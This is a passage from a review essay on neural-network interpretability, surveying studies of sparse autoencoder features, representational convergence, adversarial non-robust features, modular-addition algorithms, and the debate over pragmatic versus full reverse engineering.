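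The labels were also poor at distinguishing similar features. More than 150 features across the 32 layers had labels that mentioned coffee, and three with the same label behaved differently. For each of the five coffee features in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés, and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. Only two of the five lists got the strongest response from the feature with the matching label. Picking features at random would give one match on average.

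Some of the evidence about steering is weaker. Steering with a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at low strength, and to tennis only at a higher strength. Each output is a single continuation sampled with some randomness, so the soccer answer may be due to chance. Ronge and colleagues also chose their examples to show that failures exist. We can't tell from their results what share of labels is wrong, or whether the much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had the same problems to the same degree.

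### People locating and naming visual features

A label that works for a language model may still not help a person. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested people directly, first checking the method used in earlier studies. Participants in those studies saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but participants still got 60.0% right for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could rule out an answer by seeing what the unit did not respond to.

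Their own study, which has no wrong answers to eliminate, covers six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which train on broad data and serve many tasks, and are about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and, for each of 559 photographs, selected the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction.

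For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it strongly and nine photographs with heatmaps of where it is active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

A click's score depends on how its location ranks among all the pixels in the feature's heatmap. A location with the average activation scores 50, and the strongest location scores 100. If the average activation is at the 80th percentile of the heatmap, a click at the 95th percentile scores 50 + 50 × (95 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 87.5.

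For descriptions, "fit" is how closely the description matches the regions that activate the feature, as scored by a separate image-and-text model. Descriptions of unrelated features have an average fit of 0.19. "Agreement" is how similar different people's descriptions are.

| Model | Location score | Description fit | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
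| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better than every foundation model on all three measures of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, which they located least accurately and agreed on least, so people can be confident about a feature they have misunderstood.

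Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability. Across the six models, location scores correlated at −0.48 with accuracy on ImageNet and −0.54 with performance at dividing a scene into objects. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but with six models only a correlation stronger than about 0.8 would be, so the results are consistent with either independence or a moderate trade-off. The comparison between kinds of training includes only one supervised model of the right size, and the test photographs came from ImageNet, which may favour models that learned to label such images.

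Interpretability was more closely related to how concentrated a feature's activity is. Models whose features are active in small regions scored better on location (a correlation of 0.91) and description fit (0.99). The scoring method doesn't seem to explain this, since it slightly penalises concentrated features. A random click would average 35 in the example above, compared with 50 on an evenly spread heatmap. Models that group objects into broad categories as people do also scored higher, although that result was significant on only one of two datasets.

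### Dictionaries built from labelled attributes

For a narrow task, researchers can specify the features in advance. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The paper describes each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

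The researchers built a supervised feature dictionary, which has one direction for each value of each attribute:

direction for value v = average activation when the attribute is v − average activation overall

Suppose the average activation is (2, 2) overall, (5, 2) when Mary is the recipient, and (2, 6) when Anna is. Subtracting the overall average gives a direction of (3, 0) for Mary and (0, 4) for Anna. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna in the activation (5, 3), a researcher subtracts (3, 0) and adds (0, 4), which gives (2, 7). Simple averages work here because the attributes vary independently. *SAGE* (2024) describes a least-squares version, which Makelov and colleagues recommend for the general case.

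Each edit was tested by comparing the model's next word after the edit with the word it predicts when activations are inserted from a sentence that really has the new value. Edits that removed one supervised direction and added another gave the same word more than 80% of the time.

Sparse autoencoders did worse. Editing features from those trained on the task's own sentences could change the order of the names, but it changed the recipient's name only slightly, even with up to six features edited. Autoencoders trained on general text often needed edits to 32 or more features for a noticeable effect, and they did about as well as task-specific ones with directions frozen at random values. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their autoencoders exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

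The known attributes also exposed two errors that would be hard to see without them. At one location in the model, the activations contained both names, and removing either changed the model's answer. The autoencoders found features for individual recipients but few for the repeated names, whose directions were slightly shorter. Shrinking the recipients' directions in the activations produced more features for repeated names. An autoencoder can therefore miss a concept that the model uses. The second error was that the autoencoders split the order of the names, which has only two values, into many features with no clear meaning.

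### Simple probes on known concepts

If extracted features correspond well to human concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players' names. They compared probes trained on autoencoder features with five ordinary methods trained directly on a language model's activations.

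For each of 113 tasks, researchers picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and tested it on separate data. Adding autoencoder probes to the candidates changed the choice in 14 tasks and made the average test result slightly worse. Autoencoder probes did not help on average when there were few examples, one answer was rare, or some training labels were wrong. They also often did worse than an ordinary linear probe when the test text differed from the training text, such as when it was in another language.

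One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the two classes included one for living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature whose label best fitted the task raised the AUC on the altered text by 0.024. The labels helped here because a model could use them to rank the features by relevance. On another task, recognising politicians among historical figures, reducing eight features to one worsened the result.

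### Protein models and an expert database

Protein models have a better standard for comparison than most language models. Swiss-Prot is a database in which experts have recorded the active sites, binding sites and other known parts of proteins. *InterPLM* (2024) compares these records with features extracted from a protein language model. It uses a modified F1 score because many features cover only part of a region that the database treats as a whole. The extracted features matched more of the recorded concepts than the model's own units did.

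The study also used randomised models as a control. None of their features matched a biological concept in Swiss-Prot, but hundreds matched individual types of amino acid, the building blocks of proteins. A match with a Swiss-Prot concept such as an active site is therefore evidence of what the model learned, unlike a match with an amino acid.

Even when a feature does match a concept, the match is often imprecise. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts a concept as found if some feature reaches an F1 score above 0.5. For the larger models it covers, which have about 3 billion parameters, the median best score per concept was around 0.4, so the typical concept had no feature that met this threshold.

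*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures, reports the largest recent comparison. The model's developers compared up to 16,384 features with 9,276 concepts on 100,000 proteins. Most of the features they could label detect a family of proteins or a structural unit, but are active at only a few positions in each protein. Missing database entries count as errors, so the scores underestimate the true agreement. But with about 152 million possible pairs of a feature and a concept, some will match by chance. The developers have not removed or added any feature to test its effect.

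### Different seeds and sizes

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it again with a different seed (the number that sets those weights) might produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained for Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

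Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and differing only in random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. A larger share of features reappeared than in Paulo and Belrose's study, possibly because the dictionary was smaller or the model was different.

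Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%. The type of autoencoder mattered more. With the ReLU and penalty described above, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The labels of unstable features more often described fragments of words, and a language model given only a feature's label could predict with 88% accuracy whether the feature was stable.

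An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise, because different runs may learn features that look different but cover the same set of patterns, like the rotated pairs of edge filters discussed earlier. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 true features in a single plane and 80 others in unrestricted directions. Different runs found the 80 almost every time but divided up the plane differently, so the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied much the same region in every run. But that region covers roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing the region does little to locate any individual feature.

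Matching directions may not be enough either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two runs can learn fairly similar dictionaries and still activate different features on the same input.

The size of the dictionary also changes the features. Ronge and colleagues cite an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, where one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A larger dictionary may reveal finer detail that was already in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders may also learn narrow combinations of concepts because these make the reconstruction sparser, which is why the direction (0.6, 0.8) was learned in the simple example above. There may therefore be no single correct number of San Francisco features in the model itself.

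### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders can recover known features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

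They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and restricted some of them to directions close to their random starting values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a known concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the restricted version, training could still move each random starting direction a long way towards a concept. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept unrelated to that value. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

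Completely frozen directions are a fairer baseline. They did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing, but in one comparison they detected known concepts as accurately as the fully trained autoencoder (0.70 for both). With 73,728 features to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. In another baseline, the researchers froze the encoder's weights, so random projections determined what activated each feature. About 30% of the features still had label scores above 0.7.

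Gerasimov and colleagues instead trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. These autoencoders could still get high label scores, but few of their features reappeared with a different seed, so stability distinguished the trained model from the random one when labels did not.

### Names given before and after

A feature specified in advance has a value for every input before anyone looks at the network. This let McGrath and colleagues find the chess positions where their probe disagreed most with Stockfish. But with a label like "references to coffee", someone has to decide whether a passage about a café counts, and may do so after seeing whether the network's feature was active.

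Someone who labels a feature after it is extracted can also choose from an almost unlimited number of descriptions, and a wider choice makes chance matches more likely. Koo and Eddy's DNA filters, for example, matched JASPAR motifs that nobody had planted in the data. There are far more possible free-text descriptions than JASPAR motifs, so finding one that fits is weaker evidence than a JASPAR match.

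The problem remains when researchers specify the concept first but then search thousands of features for the best match, as the result for frozen directions shows. Such a search needs a random baseline too.

Specifying concepts in advance also limits researchers to finding what they thought to look for. *Position* (2025), a defence of sparse autoencoders, argues that the negative results concern known concepts, and that the method is more useful for discovering unknown ones. Its examples include finding which properties of a headline predict how many readers engage with it. Researchers can then test a label found this way by fixing its wording, writing passages that separate it from rival descriptions, and predicting the feature's response to each passage before running the model.

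## Is resemblance to human designs the right test of interpretability?

Every comparison so far has relied on the idea that finding a matching human design helps people understand a learned feature. Some researchers expect matches to be common because they think different networks tend to learn the same meaningful features. Others point to networks that depend on patterns people cannot see, or that behave alike but work differently inside. A few doubt that trained features are the right thing to study.

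### Features that recur across networks

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that similar features, connected in similar ways, form in different networks and for different tasks, a claim they call universality. They found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet and two other kinds of image network. They also found a couple of simple features again in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

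"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal. Units in two networks can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as the texture of fur in one network and the body of a dog in the other. Finding the same pattern of weights across several layers of many networks would be much better evidence.

If universality holds, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it for each new network. If it fails, they would have to focus on a few important models. But even if universality holds, a feature could recur in every network without resembling anything a person has designed.

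Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader claim. They argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some train on images and others on text. They did not match individual features. Instead, they compared which inputs each network treats as similar, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. For one image, find the ten other images with the most similar activations in a vision model.
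2. For its caption, find the ten other captions with the most similar activations in a language model.
3. Count how many items appear in both lists, and divide by ten.

If two items appear in both lists, the score is 0.2. The two models' alignment is the average score over all the images. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike.

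Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for models that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In an idealised world, such a model makes the similarity of observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

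log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, they occur together 5 times as often as they would if they were independent, and their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. This value depends only on the events, so a model trained on images of them and a model trained on text about them should learn the same similarity.

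The argument requires each observation to identify its event exactly, but captions and photographs don't do this. A caption leaves out most of what an eclipse looks like, and no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improved the alignment, as this explanation predicts.

One of their examples does involve a human design. They worked out how similar colours are from which words occur together in text, and separately from which colours occur together in photographs. Both sets of similarities resembled those in CIELAB, a colour space that people designed to match human perception.

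### What the alignment scores measure

The highest alignment between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was mostly noise or a real difference. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more items to choose from:

| Items to choose from | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
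|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small collection, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection grew, so size alone does not explain the fall in agreement between vision and language models. Their agreement also stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1% of the collection. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

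Chance can inflate alignment scores too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures give high scores to unrelated activations when a network has many units and the test has few inputs. Researchers also often report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 30-layer networks have 900 such pairs, and the best score among them may be high by chance.

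They correct for this by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole search, and counting only similarity that exceeds what the shuffled data produce. Afterwards, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test, so the surviving agreement may also concern broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that some agreement beyond close neighbours also survives a correction for chance, but weakens considerably as the measure becomes stricter about exact distances.

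Shuffling captions does not control for architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Some of the similarity between trained models must therefore come from their shared architecture. Trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

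*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that networks that converge may share a statistical model of their data, but that this does not establish that they represent a single underlying reality.

Measuring alignment by the similarities between inputs has a practical limit for interpretability. Rotating all of a network's activations leaves those similarities unchanged, so two networks could be perfectly aligned without having a single matching unit.

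### Rotating a layer's axes

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested what such a rotation does to the features that people can name. They used images with labels for 1,197 concepts. People had marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel and had labelled textures and scenes for whole images, while a program had generated the colour labels. For each unit, they marked the image regions with its strongest 0.5% of activations and compared them with the regions for each concept:

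score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

If a unit's regions cover 60 pixels, the lamps cover 100, and 20 pixels are in both, the score is 20/140, or 0.14. The researchers counted a unit as a detector if its score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass even if only 8% of each overlaps the other. People accepted the resulting labels for 71% of the interpretable units in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% in the first.

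The researchers then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the fifth layer, so each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Yet the layer contained the same information, and the next layer could undo the rotation and give the same output for every image.

A case with two units shows why. Suppose one unit detects lamps and the other wheels. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new units are

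r₁ = (lamp + wheel) / √2 and r₂ = (wheel − lamp) / √2

A 45-degree rotation changes activations of 2 for lamp and 0 for wheel to r₁ ≈ 1.4 and r₂ ≈ −1.4, and activations of 0 and 2 to r₁ ≈ 1.4 and r₂ ≈ 1.4. The first new unit has the same activation in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a lamp from a wheel, but (r₁ − r₂)/√2 recovers the lamp detector exactly.

Earlier researchers had claimed that single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. The 80% fall contradicts this, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports significant falls in two more networks. A likely reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the original axes a special role during training.

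The experiment also shows that interpretability is separate from ability, since rotating a network's axes leaves far fewer nameable units but doesn't change its decisions. Rotated edge filters can likewise give the same pooled response. A researcher who finds few matches with human concepts may therefore be examining the wrong axes. Probes and sparse autoencoders are less prone to this problem because they can find directions that don't align with any single unit.

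### Predictive patterns that people do not see

A more serious possibility is that a network relies on patterns that no human design captures. The main evidence is adversarial examples, inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. People usually can't tell the changed image from the original.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these changes exploit real patterns in the data. They call such patterns non-robust features: they predict the correct label well, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Their best-known experiment works like this:

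1. Take a photograph of a dog, and change it very slightly so that a trained network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the changed photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
3. Do the same throughout the training set, with various classes.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network learned from pictures that humans would consider wrongly labelled, yet it classified ordinary photographs well. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

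*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* also includes the reverse experiment, in which networks were trained on images without non-robust features. These networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Non-robust features would also explain why a change that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture. If this explanation is right, they are an example of universality in features that have no human counterpart.

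A researcher who judges a network by its resemblance to human designs might correctly identify an ear detector and a fur detector and still miss patterns that the network needs for its accuracy.

Later work suggests that the gap between human and network features is smaller than it first appeared. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a study in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, so a small pattern that looks like noise by itself may belong to a larger pattern that people recognise. Other non-robust features are artefacts of a particular dataset and have no such connection.

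*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the patterns are, because they work well when a network trains on labels but much less well under methods that learn from unlabelled images. This suggests that they are shortcuts for one kind of training. Shortcuts still affect the decisions of a network that uses them, so an explanation that leaves them out would be incomplete.

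### Two ways to add on a clock

Even when people know a good algorithm for a task, a network may use another one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number, in this case 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that a network placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles, as a person might on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. They found that similar networks often used another procedure, the Pizza algorithm, which also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

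Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers. The two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees, and the correct answers score as follows:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
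|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. The Clock requires multiplication, which transformers can do through attention, the step that passes information between inputs. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU can easily provide. In a network with its attention held constant, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores for a single circle, and the Clock formula explained 75%. As the researchers gave attention a larger role, networks switched from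 Pizza to Clock.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles.

Both networks arrange the numbers in a circle in the first step, but they differ in what they do with the circle. Someone who had examined only the first step would have concluded that both networks worked like a clock.

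Two later papers dispute that the algorithms are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one method, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

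The networks use a looser version that works even when p is prime. Each unit responds to a group of possible answers close together on one circle, and the groups from different circles overlap at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded two networks trained by Zhong and colleagues, one described as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. They studied all the units that belong to one circle together, instead of one at a time. In both networks, the units' inputs formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

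The networks' outputs still differ. The correct answer's score depends more on the distance between a and b in the Pizza network than in the other. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on the level of description. Architecture also still mattered in the later study, where a network that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc.

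The Clock was a plausible explanation because it matched a procedure that everyone knows and the network solved the task perfectly. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, however, it was not faithful to how the network computes its answers.

### One skull from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers could also draw each hidden unit's activation as a picture and see how the skull takes shape from layer to layer.

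The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing favourites from 15 pictures. The program then made altered copies of the networks that had generated those favourites. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues started the same architecture from random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the finished skull.

The two networks produced practically identical pictures in different ways. In the bred network, early units were symmetrical, and later ones corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the last layer, and changing a weight distorted the picture with no clear meaning.

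Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in several places. It is entangled because a change to one part of the picture also disturbs unrelated parts.

The rotation experiment suggests the objection that the trained network might contain the same tidy features along different axes. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked at other combinations of units. They also changed all the weights together in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. As before, only the bred skull varied in meaningful ways.

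The bred network may be tidily organised because of how people selected it. Visitors to Picbreeder chose from altered copies at every step, which favours networks that still produce appealing pictures after small changes. The trained network only had to match one fixed image, so nothing in its training rewarded sensible variations. The detailed comparisons also cover only three Picbreeder images.

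The evidence about large models is less direct. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. This could mean that it handled addition separately for different kinds of object. They note that larger models may stop making such errors even if their internal organisation is no better, so correct answers would not show that a model adds all kinds of object in the same way.

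A search for a human design can therefore fail either because the researcher looked in the wrong place or because the network does the job without any distinct part that corresponds to the design.

### Studying how a network learns

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, conclude that understanding should come from a network's objective, architecture and learning rule instead of its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people who work with such networks understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights that nobody can summarise.

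Their main argument is that some tasks cannot be compressed into a few rules without losing much that matters. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody knows a comparable list for Go, and they argue that the rules left out of any short list would still matter a great deal. Recognising objects is similar, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that has learned such facts has to store them, so a short description of the network will leave most of them out. They add that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters.

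Some of the clearest explanations in earlier sections do come from the recipe. Koo and Eddy used the size of a DNA network's pooling window to predict whether its first filters would contain whole motifs. Saxe and colleagues explained why even random filters respond most strongly to stripes.

But the recipe leaves a lot about the trained network undetermined. The audio filters in Anderson and colleagues' experiments mostly kept the spacing they started with, so the same objective, architecture and learning rule led to different filter banks. The recipe alone also can't explain why a trained network made a particular decision, which is often what a user wants to know.

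A network that is hard to compress as a whole may still have parts that compress well. The curve circuit in InceptionV1, for example, was regular enough that a short program could generate it. Lillicrap and Kording accept that incomplete descriptions can be useful for prediction, and that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet. They also suggest looking for a proof that such understanding is impossible.

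### Different aims, and models that are readable by design

Some of these disagreements arise because people want different things from interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the word covers several distinct aims, and that researchers often claim a model is interpretable without saying which one they mean. Examples from earlier sections illustrate four of them:

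| Aim | What a person should be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the model | Work through the whole calculation in reasonable time | The expert's 13 patterns for detecting gaming |
| Understand each part | Give a meaning to every input and weight | One of Pinto and Paquette's filters |
| Understand the training | Explain how the learning method behaves | Saxe and colleagues' proof about pooled filters |
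| Explain results afterwards | Get useful information about a decision or feature | A written label for an autoencoder feature |

A model can meet one aim and fail another. Pinto and Paquette's filters, for instance, meet the second aim but are too numerous to meet the first. Lipton also warns that a simple linear model is not necessarily easier to understand than a deep network, because its inputs may be heavily processed. Matching a feature with a human design mainly helps people understand the model's parts.

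Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a model used for decisions that seriously affect people should be interpretable from the start, which would avoid the matching problem. An explanation added later cannot be fully accurate, because an explanation that reproduced the model perfectly would be the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

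One of Rudin's examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system whose formula is secret. She concludes that people too readily assume a readable model must be less accurate.

The usual reply is that this approach works best when each input already means something, as age or previous offences do, unlike a single pixel. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, so that a user can see which resemblances led to the decision. The comparison still uses learned features, so a person may not know which properties the network used to match two parts.

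Readability lets people see a rule and object to it, whether or not an expert would have written it, but it does not guarantee that the rule is right or fair.

### Full reverse engineering or practical tools

Researchers who study networks after training disagree about how much understanding to aim for. The most ambitious aim is full reverse engineering, a step-by-step account of how a network computes its outputs. Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from this aim over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and tracks progress with "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for those problems.

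By this standard, a feature that resembles a human concept has no special value unless it helps with a task. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, for example, autoencoder features had readable labels but gave no overall advantage over ordinary probes.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal. It argues that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is really happening in a network, and that claims that the field is dead are exaggerated. As evidence of progress, it cites research, including recent work on sparse circuits, in which circuits are becoming simpler and passing stricter tests of faithfulness.

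A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues, much as Lillicrap and Kording might, that reality is very detailed, AI systems take on much of that detail, and no person could hold all of it in mind. The commenter also considers a weaker goal, being able to answer any specific question about a network given enough time. Similarly, a reader can look up any fact in a library without knowing the whole collection.

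*The pragmatic interpretability trap* acknowledges the appeal of the pragmatic approach when safety work is urgent, but objects to judging interpretability tools by their effect on a chosen measure. The muon study in particle physics shows one way this could go wrong. The classifier built from human-designed observables matched the network's AUC but not its individual decisions, so a team using AUC as its proxy task would have counted the classifier as a complete success.
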